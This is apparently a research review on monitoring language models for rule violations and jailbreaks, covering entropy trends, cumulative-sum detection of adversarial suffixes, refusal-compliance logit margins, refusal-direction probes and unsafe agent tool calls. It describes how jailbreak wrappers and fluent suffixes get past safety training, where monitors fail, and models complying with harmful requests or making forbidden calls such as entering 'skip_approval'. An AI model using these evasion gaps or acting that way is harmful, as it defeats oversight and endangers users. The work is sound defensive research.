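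Priming also differs between models. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (*Don't Think of the White Bear*, 2025) gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X" followed by filler text of varying length. The forbidden word was generally more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest filler, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none of this effect. A recent mention alone can also make a word more probable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a ban.

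Rana looked for where compliance and failure diverge using the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The forbidden word becomes probable only in the late layers, which is also where failures and successes diverge. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. For high-pressure prompts that included the ban, the final layer's feed-forward part added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, these contributions were nearly identical for the two groups of prompts, so the difference comes from how the model processes the instruction.

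Rana then tested cause and effect by copying hidden states from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position just before the answer. On prompts where the model had complied, copying the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, so the late hidden state was carrying the suppression. On prompts where the model had failed, copying layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so in these cases the ban had made the word more likely. This second result probably overstates how common priming is, because Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from all five rows of the table. About 70% of failures come from the last row, whereas priming is typical of failures at low pressure.

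Mann and colleagues found that the most influential attention heads were in the middle layers, not the late ones. A probe trained to detect a failing ban might therefore need to use a different layer in each model, as the loop probes did.

### Entropy while the rule is in force

Rana reports the forbidden word's probability under the ban but not the token entropy, and the probabilities allow only a partial guess at it. At high pressure, the word's first token had an average final probability of 0.86 in failures, so the model was usually confident as it broke the rule. In successes the average was 0.22, but the entropy also depends on how the model divided the remaining 0.78 among other tokens, which Rana doesn't report. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether entropy under the ban is lower in violations than in compliant answers.

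In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured entropy with the rules in place. They tested four models with 4 to 13 billion parameters on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.50 for predicting violations, and 0.46 to 0.53 for rules about keywords, which include forbidden words. Chance is 0.5, so entropy was not a useful warning, and if anything violations came with slightly lower entropy. Perplexity, which is based on how surprising the chosen tokens were, did no better, at 0.43 to 0.48.

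The hidden states held more information. Linear probes reached 0.72 to 0.79 when violations were easy to spot and 0.61 to 0.72 on more realistic answers, but fell below 0.60 when errors were subtle. Heo and colleagues scored finished responses, so even the better figures measure detection rather than advance warning. Averaging over a whole response may also have hidden a brief change in entropy around the forbidden word.

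Models also fail confidently at tasks other than following rules. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 uncertainty measures on programs written by four open models. The best measure for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and programs that failed their tests often had about the same token confidence as those that passed. A model can write a wrong program or a forbidden word fluently, and entropy alone doesn't show whether it is making a mistake or which kind.

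### Sudden breaks in long conversations

A one-word answer leaves no time for a warning to build up. In a long conversation, a model's adherence to a rule might instead weaken over many turns, which would give a monitor more time to detect the problem. A student who expected this gradual weakening ran 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B and mostly did not find it, according to results the student posted on an online forum.

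In 14 of the dialogues, the rule was never to use contractions such as "don't". The other 12 were attempts to jailbreak the model. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these the change was sharp, most often around turn 10. The student found no rise in variability beforehand, although some theories of tipping points predict one. But the hidden states came from only every fifth turn, so a change that took three or four turns could look like a single step.

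The student describes compliance as "high-entropy" and violation as a collapse into a few tight clusters. This is not token entropy. It refers to how the hidden states are arranged, which the student measured with a silhouette score. For a single hidden state, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Violating states averaged 0.606 and compliant ones 0.209.

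These scores are weak evidence that compliant states are more spread out. The score depends only on ratios of distances, so making every distance ten times as large would not change it. A single tight ball of states would also score low, because it contains no separate clusters. The scores do suggest that the violating states fall into distinct groups, but only tentatively, because the three groups had 16, 4 and 1 members.

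The early-warning result is weaker still. Hidden states at turn 5 predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether a dialogue would end in a violation. All 12 jailbreak dialogues ended in one, so only the 14 contraction dialogues could test the prediction, and 71.4% means 10 of them were predicted correctly. Nine of the 14 ended in a violation, so predicting a violation every time would have been right nine times. The best pair of layers reached 85.7%, or 12 of 14, but with 80 layers to choose from and so few dialogues, some pair was likely to do well by luck. The student calls the work exploratory and stresses the small sample, the single model family and the lack of any causal test.

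Hidden states moved in a similar direction when the model started using contractions and when it gave in to jailbreaks, with a similarity of 0.86. If this finding holds up, a probe trained on harmless rules could detect dangerous violations. However, violations come later in a conversation than compliance does, so the shared direction might partly reflect conversation length.

A larger study suggests that turn 10 is not a general breaking point. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, then filled the conversation with up to 50 prewritten replies in which the model appeared to answer differently. Compliance tended to drop sharply when the instruction was to repeat a fixed phrase, and more gradually when it called for full responses, such as translations. Llama-3.1-70B's compliance fell to half or less at 50 prewritten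 replies for fixed phrases and at 16 for full responses. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the figures were 1 and 43. These are averages over many conversations, so a gradual decline could still consist of sudden breaks at different points in individual conversations.

### From trivial rules to serious ones

Rana's ban forbids the correct answer, sometimes leaving no good alternative. For example, no other single word names the capital of France, so the model must either break the ban or fail to answer the question. Much of its confidence when it says "Paris" comes from how easy the question is. A request for a scam letter is different, because safety training has made refusal the usual response. The equivalent of P₀ would be the chance that the same model complies without its safety training, and we can't measure that by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

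Models also keep some rules better than others. In Camassa and Shiller's fixed-phrase tests, models followed 32% of instructions to say that they love being helpful and 18% of instructions to say that they hate it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that conflicted with it, while Llama-3.3-70B followed both kinds at almost the same rate. A model like Claude would probably break a rule that its training supports less easily than its failure rates on arbitrary rules suggest.

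In the Taboo experiment, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules more often when it reasoned before answering, in 97.4% of descriptions compared with 72.2% without reasoning. Rana's model had to answer immediately. A model that reasons first gives a monitor more text to read before a violation begins, and its confidence in the final word may depend on that text.

Newer models still break simple rules, particularly when a prompt contains several. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 checkable rules per prompt. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all of them on 64% of prompts. Many of these rules require careful tracking, such as keeping to an exact word count, so the failures may have more to do with the difficulty of tracking than with a strong tendency to produce forbidden text. Models told to avoid a letter tended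 to use it almost immediately or not at all, so bans can leave very little time for a warning even in longer answers.

One finding that does carry over is that a model can confidently break a rule stated in its prompt, so low entropy is not a sign of compliance. It doesn't justify an alarm either, because even in the riskiest row of Rana's table, 56% of answers obeyed the ban.

P₀ may be more useful before deployment than during it. Someone writing a rule for a model can run typical requests without the rule and count how often the model does the forbidden thing. If it nearly always does, the rule opposes a strong default and probably needs a filter as backup. Rana recommends this kind of check but leaves safety rules to future work.

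## Jailbreak prompts: entropy before the answer begins

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Some wrap a harmful request in a story or role-play, some disguise its wording, and some add text found by computer search to make refusal less likely. The whole attack is in the prompt, so a monitor can examine it before the model starts to answer. Any alarm at this stage comes before the onset of a violation, which avoids the timing problem that made entropy useless as a warning of loops. However, the model may still refuse a prompt that looks like an attack.

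A model also computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in the prompt, although the user has already supplied the real one. The entropy of these predictions measures how hard the user's text is to predict at that point. It doesn't directly measure uncertainty about how to answer.

### Entropy trends in the middle layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, studied how this entropy changes over the course of a prompt, and at different depths in the model. They used the logit lens, the same tool that Rana applied to forbidden words. It takes the matrix W that turns the last hidden state into logits, with one row for each vocabulary entry, and applies it to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

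p = softmax(W h)

Suppose h is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has two entries, "cat" with row (1, 0) and "dog" with row (0, 1). The logits are then 2 and 1, the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy 0.58 nats. The result is only approximate, because the model wasn't trained to apply this matrix to its middle layers.

Repeating the calculation at every token gives a series of entropies for each layer. Nikolenko and colleagues did this at eight layers per model. They summarised each series with level features, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation, which ignore the order of the values, and trend features, which depend on the order.

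Take the series 5, 3, 4, 2, 1. Three of its four steps go down, so its monotonicity, the share of steps in a chosen direction, is 0.75 for the downward direction. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions, not just neighbours:

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

Entropy rises in one of the ten pairs and falls in nine, so τ is −0.8. Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the entropies' ranks and their positions, is −0.9. Reversing the series would make both coefficients positive but leave the mean and standard deviation unchanged.

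The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three benchmarks of requests that a safe model should refuse. Most of these requests are undisguised, so they are not jailbreaks in the strict sense. The harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary requests to assistants, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. Pairing each harmful set with each harmless one gives six comparisons, and the table shows the average AUROCs. A falling trend counted as the sign of harm on Llama and Qwen, while a rising trend did on Gemma.

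| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about 69% of the way up | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, about 69% of the way up | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Kendall's τ, final layer | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |
| Mean entropy, about 69% of the way up | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Mean entropy, near the output | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the mean and variance of entropy carry little signal, that the trend carries much more, and that it is clearest in the middle layers. At 69% depth, the trend does beat the mean on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, however, the standard deviation alone scored 0.939, about the same as monotonicity. Near the output, mean entropy came close to the best trend score on both Llama and Qwen. The advantage of the middle layers therefore applies to trends, and it is large only on Gemma, where τ falls below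 chance at the final layer. (The scores for level features come from an appendix in which every value is above 0.5, so the direction may have been chosen to suit each feature, which would flatter them.)

### What the trend may be picking up

The scores fell sharply when Nikolenko and colleagues switched to harmless prompts on sensitive subjects from JailbreakBench, such as a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Monotonicity now had an average AUROC of 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, but complete overlap would give 0.5. A lower value means that monotonicity tended to rank the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. On Llama, with StrongREJECT as the harmful set, the AUROC was 0.09.

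Nikolenko and colleagues accept that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether its meaning is harmful. Length is one obvious possibility, because the start of a text is hard to predict and entropy often falls as context builds up. Suppose entropy falls over the first ten tokens and then fluctuates at a lower level with no trend. In a 12-token prompt, entropy falls between nearly every pair of positions, and τ is about −0.98. In a 100-token prompt, most pairs lie in the flat part, and τ is only about −0.19. A short prompt would therefore look "harmful" whatever it asked for. AdvBench and JailbreakBench prompts are typically a single sentence, while the ordinary requests tend to be longer, so length could explain both the high scores and the collapse.

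On Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text, which also suggests a superficial cause. As with the loops, a longer text has more chances to produce a high maximum. Nikolenko and colleagues say that length affects entropy, but they leave comparisons with length and perplexity to future work. Hoffend (2025) found a signal in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that peaked in the middle layers and declined later, but raises similar doubts because jailbreaks have unusual structures and may simply be harder to predict.

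The choice of models also limits what the trend can mean. The Llama and Gemma versions that Nikolenko and colleagues list are base models, which have had no training in refusing requests, so their entropy can't reflect a conflict between the request and safety training.

### Adding up a sustained drift

In some attacks, the attacker appends a suffix to a malicious request, using an optimisation program to tune the suffix against the model. This gives a monitor a more specific target, because the text changes at a known point. Early suffixes were often gibberish and easy to spot by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising the tokens are on average. Newer programs produce fluent suffixes whose perplexity looks normal.

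Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting rise in entropy instead. They take their baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before the user's message. Each token's entropy H becomes a standardised value

z = (H − m) / s

where m is the median entropy over the system prompt and s is a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The monitor then updates a running sum S at every token of the user's message, much as Duan and colleagues did for loops, but with z in place of a trained classifier's score:

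S = max(0, S + z − k)

The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The constant k makes the test ignore small rises, but k is zero in the main experiments.

Here is a short run with invented values, k = 0 and h = 4.5:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 3.0 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| S | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

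The spike at token 1 is the largest value in the run, but the next three tokens cancel it and S returns to zero. The later values are each less than half the size of the spike, but they add up and trigger the alarm at token 8. A rule that flagged any z above 2 would have fired on the spike and missed the drift. The last reset puts the estimated start of the suffix at token 5. With k = 0.5, the same drift would need seven tokens to reach the threshold instead of four. Real thresholds are much higher. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's example on LLaMA-2-7B, h is 43.9, so a steady drift of 1.2 would take 37 tokens.

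The test set for each of six open chat models had 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that their perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt was therefore useless, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. The cumulative test had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.91. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, was between 0.77 and 0.85. The best monitor based on perplexity in short windows scored between 0.74 and 0.83. (Flagging every prompt would score 0.67, since half of them are attacks.)

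Most of the gain came from adding up evidence across tokens, not from entropy itself. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues got an F1 score of 0.70 when they judged entropy one token at a time and 0.82 when they used a cumulative test. The score rose to 0.87 when they ran the same test on how unlikely each actual token was, instead of on entropy. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to probes trained to detect requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their training method requires several tokens to support an alarm, because one sensitive word in a harmless context can otherwise trigger it.

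On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts that the cumulative test flagged were attacks, and in every one of these attacks the alarm came inside the suffix. This is good evidence that the test can locate a suffix, but it also means that the malicious request at the start of these attacks never set off the alarm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that plain malicious requests have much the same entropy as ordinary text, so the test would miss a simple request for a scam letter.

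The two studies also found opposite changes in entropy. Nikolenko and colleagues found that it falls over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that it rises where an attack suffix begins, in models from the same families. These results can both be true because the first study compares plain harmful requests with ordinary ones and the second looks for a change within a prompt. A monitor that looks for only one of these changes could miss prompts that show the other.

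The cumulative test also has no advantage on new kinds of attack. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and tested on that family, its average F1 score was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below windowed perplexity's. Much of the drop in F1 probably comes from the mix of prompts, since each test combined one family of 100 to 312 attacks with all 1,012 harmless prompts. Attackers could also search for suffixes that keep entropy steady, which these experiments did not try.

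Even so, the test takes little compute, so it can be useful as a filter in front of a better one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, and called LLaMA Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, only when the cumulative score was high enough. This avoided 34 to 42% of the calls, depending on the version of LLaMA Guard, with about the same F1 score as checking every prompt. A false alarm here causes one extra call, which is much less of a problem than wrongly blocking a user.

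### Predicting the spread of possible answers

The entropy of a prompt's tokens gives little direct information about the answer. Semantic entropy is a more direct measure, calculated by sampling several answers to the same prompt, grouping them by meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. Suppose all refusals count as one group and all compliant answers as another. If ten answers split evenly between the two, the semantic entropy is 0.693 nats. If all ten are refusals, it is zero.

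Plain semantic entropy is zero whether all ten sampled answers refuse in the same way or all ten comply in the same way, so it can't tell a reliable refusal from a reliable violation. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of language models attempting research on their own, describes a project that ran into this problem. The project began by testing semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector and ended by investigating why it failed. The revised hypothesis was that most missed attacks produced near-duplicate answers.

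Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, use a version of semantic entropy that accounts for safety as well as the spread of meanings. Sampling many answers to every prompt would be slow, so they train probes to predict the score from the hidden states before the model writes anything. This builds on *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which showed that the hidden state at the last token of a question contains information about the semantic entropy of the answers.

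Unlike the cumulative test, this method needs training and access to hidden states, but its scores are much higher. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, the probes had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. Labeling every prompt harmful would have been 58% accurate. Yigit and colleagues report that the probes need a hundredth as much computation as methods that sample several answers.

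The probes learn from a score based on responses, but the AUROC measures how well they separate harmful prompts from benign ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt could produce the same 0.989 with no violations to predict. Plain requests are also easier to separate than disguised ones. *Before the Last Token* examines probes that read the prompt's last token and were trained only on undisguised harmful and benign requests. They caught most plain harmful prompts, but missed many jailbreaks and flagged some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

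### From a suspicious prompt to a violating answer

Nikolenko and colleagues, Alshaalan and Rodrigues, and Yigit and colleagues all report scores for labels on the prompt, which mark whether it is harmful or whether it has a suffix. Nikolenko and colleagues say they did not check whether any prompt produced a violation. Testing whether a signal warns of a violation requires labels on the response.

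The same kind of attack can succeed on one model and fail on another. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) identified refusals by searching responses for typical refusal phrases. By this measure, Llama-3-8B refused none of 50 disguised harmful requests and Falcon3-7B refused all 50. A monitor that predicted a violation for every disguised request would therefore have been right every time on Llama and wrong every time on Falcon.

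*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a score that recognises harmful prompts also predicts harmful answers. The researchers wrote a plain version and a jailbreak version of each of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered all of them, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. A classifier trained on harmful and safe prompts computes the main score from the model's attention, not its entropy.

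Wrapping the harmful requests raised their success rate from 5% to 27%. It also lowered the score's AUROC for telling harmful prompts from benign ones from 0.936 to a still respectable 0.803. But among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the score's AUROC for predicting which would succeed was only 0.220, because the 27 successful attacks were mostly rated less suspicious than the 73 that the model refused.

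Luo and colleagues then used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. It blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed and only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded, which reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. Only 11% of these 35 alarms came before a real violation, and any alarms on benign prompts would lower that share. Someone who wants to keep attackers out may not mind blocking attempts that would have failed, but as warnings that the model is about to break a rule, most of these alarms are false.

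A possible explanation is that a disguise weakens the features that mark a request as harmful, so the model is less likely to refuse and a monitor that reads the same features is less likely to flag the request. Luo and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and their results don't establish the cause. The reversal also didn't appear on Mistral, which already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests and where the score was close to chance at 0.491. The main result rests on only 27 successes, although it was the same when a second judge counted 14.

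None of this tests entropy trends or the cumulative sum against actual answers. The nearest comparison is Luo and colleagues' test of perplexity, a measure of how surprising a prompt is, on 350 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 133 of which succeeded. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.487, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The attention features did, however, contain information about whether an attack would succeed. When Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same features to separate successful attacks from failed ones, its AUROC on the wrapped requests was 0.930. It fell to 0.875 on a type of wrapper left out of training and to 0.725 on the WildJailbreak prompts. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods, and Luo and colleagues note that such probes can do worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

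## Refuse or comply: the logit margin in the first tokens

A monitor can track a model's logit margin between refusal and compliance at each token as the model answers a jailbreak prompt. Park and colleagues tested whether this margin predicts which jailbreaks succeed. They gave each of four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) 60 harmful requests from JailbreakBench under three kinds of attack: a multi-turn conversation, an optimised suffix and a fixed template. Llama Guard 3 classified 285 of the 720 attempts (39.6%) as successful.

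### From word lists to a margin

The researchers handwrote a list of 26 refusal entries, including "Sorry", "I cannot", "policy" and "illegal", and a list of 21 compliance entries, including "Sure", "Here's", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". They split each phrase into tokens and ignored the order of the tokens, so a high score for the digit "1" counts towards compliance at any point in the text. For Llama, the lists came to about 100 tokens.

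The margin at step t is

Sₜ = Cₜ − Rₜ

where Cₜ is the average of the ten highest logits on the compliance list and Rₜ is the same average for the refusal list. With two tokens instead of ten, compliance logits of 14 and 12 and refusal logits of 11 and 9 give 13 − 10 = +3, which leans towards compliance.

The two summaries of the margin that matter most for monitoring are its average over the first five tokens and its crossing time, the first step at which it drops below zero. For one harmful question put to Mistral, the margin crossed zero at step 5 in a multi-turn attack that failed and at step 42 in a template attack that succeeded.

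Park and colleagues also class each combination of model and attack by when its successful attacks start to look harmless. They compare three average margins:

RP = (successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (harmless requests − all harmful requests)

The harmless requests use the same attack wrapper. An RP of 0 means successful attacks look like the average harmful request, and an RP of 1 means they look like the harmless ones. For template attacks on Llama, RP was 0.35 just before the answer and 0.84 when averaged over the answer, so this combination is classed as "in-generation". Four of the 12 combinations were in-generation, and three were "pre-generation", meaning RP was higher before the answer. The other five, including all three on Qwen, showed no reliable difference.

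Attacks with similar success rates can work differently. Template attacks on Llama, which succeeded 55% of the time, are classed as in-generation, while suffix attacks on Mistral, which succeeded 57% of the time, are classed as pre-generation. Assigning a class requires knowing which attacks succeeded, so the classes can't be used to warn of a violation. RP also shrinks as attacks succeed more often, because the successes then make up most of the "all harmful requests" average.

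### What five tokens predict

The average logit margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.771, and the two groups' means were more than one standard deviation apart (Cohen's d > 1.0). The AUROC was 0.680 just before the answer, 0.723 over the first three tokens and 0.758 over the whole response. The useful information therefore comes early, and averaging over the whole response was no better than averaging over the first five tokens.

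These figures pool all 12 combinations, which makes the margin look more predictive, because a score can do well on pooled data just by separating easy targets from hard ones, without predicting which attacks on a given model will work. Within single combinations, the five-token AUROC averaged 0.717 and ranged from 0.52 for multi-turn attacks on Qwen to 0.96 for suffix attacks on Llama, only five of which succeeded. Crossing time scored higher than a simple refusal-keyword baseline on the pooled data (0.784 vs. 0.748) but lower within combinations (0.679 vs. 0.702).

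The success labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 240 responses, many of which they had picked because automatic judges disagreed on them, and found 108 ambiguous or only partly compliant. Llama Guard agreed with the researchers on 102 of the 132 clear cases.

### Does direction explain the advantage over entropy?

In principle, the margin has an advantage over entropy because its sign distinguishes a confident refusal from a confident "Sure". The direct evidence for this is limited. On 60 Llama responses to attacks, few of which succeeded, the margin's AUROC was 0.932 and entropy's was 0.898. Entropy may have done well there only because refusals are formulaic.

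Subtracting one list's average score from the other's also removes variation that the two share. The averages rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.979, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. In a test on 11 of the combinations, the AUROC was 0.622 for the refusal list alone, 0.518 for the compliance list alone, and 0.787 for the difference between them.

A negative margin can't simply mean that the model is refusing. Park and colleagues used crossing time in a rule that stops any response whose margin hasn't dropped below zero within five tokens and replaces it with a refusal. The rule stopped no answers to plain harmless requests, so the margin must have dropped below zero within five tokens in every one of those answers.

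The rule stopped 191 of the 285 successful attacks, which cut the success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. Some of this reduction came from stopping responses indiscriminately. Against suffix attacks on Qwen, the rule stopped 41 of 46 successes, although crossing time barely separated successes from failures there (AUROC 0.519). Across all models, it also stopped 46% of answers to harmless requests in attack wrappers. A stricter version, which also required a low enough margin before the answer, reduced that share to 12.6% but prevented fewer attacks. The original rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks.

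### A warning or early detection?

The fifth margin is available once the model has written four tokens. For the scam letter, an alarm at that point is early detection if the onset is the opening "Sure", and an early warning if the onset is the letter's first sentence. Park and colleagues didn't mark onsets, so nobody can calculate an early-warning rate from their results.

For a chatbot, the later onset seems more sensible, since "Sure" harms no one. The margin then detects the model's choice and warns of the harm that would follow. The software could also hold back the first five tokens until the check is complete, and the user would barely notice the delay.

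### The refusal direction

Hidden states offer a comparison that doesn't depend on word lists. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and averaged each model's hidden states over harmful instructions and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

r = mean(h for harmful) − mean(h for harmless)

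Adding the direction r to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

To measure how far a hidden state h points along r, researchers use the projection

z = (h · r) / |r|

If r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the projection of a hidden state (2, 1) onto r is (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. A high z indicates refusal and a high margin indicates compliance, so z should fall as the margin rises.

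Park and colleagues found the expected negative correlation early in the response in 10 of their 12 combinations, using a layer halfway through each model. It was strong on Llama, between −0.70 and −0.79, but only −0.14 for template attacks on Mistral. On Qwen the correlation was positive for multi-turn attacks (+0.33) and template attacks (+0.17), which the researchers attribute to the fixed word lists. They also derived their direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may partly track the subject of a request.

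On Llama, the margin typically moved one token before the projection did. Park and colleagues suggest that the chosen token feeds back into the model and changes the next hidden state. The model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state, so hidden states in general contain the margin's information at least as early as the margin does.

The table compares AUROCs for predicting successful attacks from the first five tokens. The trained classifier uses the same hidden states but learns from labelled successes and failures.

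| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 |
| Refusal direction | 0.861 | 0.588 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| Trained classifier | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the margin did as well as the methods that need hidden states. On Qwen, only the trained classifier was much better than chance, so the hidden states contained information about the outcome that the word lists missed.

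### Harm that a model registers but doesn't act on

A jailbreak could succeed because the model doesn't recognize that a request is harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and complies anyway. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the second case is common and call it a recognition–enforcement gap.

Researchers trained a small probe at every layer of seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. Disguising harmful requests cut refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. A detector that combined several layers of Llama-3.1-8B flagged 91.1% of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark.

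But the probes may have learned something much broader than harm. Their training set consisted of 1,000 captions of explicit images and 1,000 pleasant descriptions of home life, so a probe could succeed by classifying anything unlike pleasant home life as harmful. On a separate set of 5,350 toxic and neutral texts, the accuracy, precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report for the Llama detector imply that it flagged about 96% of the neutral ones. That makes flagging 91% of jailbreaks unimpressive, and a probe that flags almost everything will also flag reworded requests. The detector did better at distinguishing harmful from harmless conversations, with 97% accuracy.

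Models that can use tools provide better evidence for the gap. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests as ordinary chat and as instructions to call a tool. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with the tool instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94% to 10%. The hidden states still separated harmful from harmless requests in both settings, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful for the models to refuse a tool call than to refuse in chat.

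Recognising harm and refusing can be separate computations. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests is nearly orthogonal to the change that accompanies a refusal, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. A model could therefore move far along one direction while barely moving along the other. A probe for harm can detect a dangerous request, but predicting a violation also requires a measure of whether the model will refuse.

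### Tool calls that look ordinary

Word lists are harder to write for agents. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models tools for finance, healthcare, education and law, and wrote 20 programs to check their tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or entering "skip_approval" in the approval ticket field. When the tools were available, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call.

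An unsafe call may begin with the same function name as a legitimate one and differ only in a later argument. Neither of Park's lists contains words that would separate the two. Someone could write new lists for a particular argument, such as "true" against "false" where the call specifies whether to include protected data. A monitor could then read a margin with a clear direction just before the model wrote the value. But this works only if the rule comes down to a few known tokens. When Yue's agent deleted her email, for example, the command would have looked the same if she had approved it.

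Comparing the start of a refusal with the start of a tool call wouldn't solve this either, because a model can produce both. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use it for harmful tasks. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the models' calls, so a monitor that treats refusal words as a sign of safety could miss the violation.

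The refusal direction works better here because it doesn't depend on the wording of the output. Gupta and colleagues measured it just before the model began to respond, and a weaker refusal signal predicted an unsafe call with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86 in all five models. An alarm at that point comes before the model has written any of the call.

The signal mostly predicts whether the model will call a tool at all. When the models called a tool in response to a harmful request, 73 to 100% of the calls were unsafe, so predicting any call was nearly the same as predicting an unsafe one. The researchers also restored the refusal signal to its level in the matching chat request. In four of the models, this prevented only 13 to 34% of unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls before the change. Of the calls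 that the five models still made, 80 to 96% were unsafe.

A harmless request should also produce a weak refusal signal, because there is nothing to refuse. An agent meant to use tools all day would produce a similarly weak signal during most of its legitimate work, and a threshold on this signal alone would flag much of that work.

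## Harmful text: probes that forecast from a safe beginning

A refusal signal read before the answer can show that a model is likely to comply, but not where a long answer will turn harmful. A reply to the request for a scam letter might open with two paragraphs on how lottery scams work, which would also fit a safe answer. Harmless openings are common, though many are short. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find the first harmful word in each response, and it was among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases.

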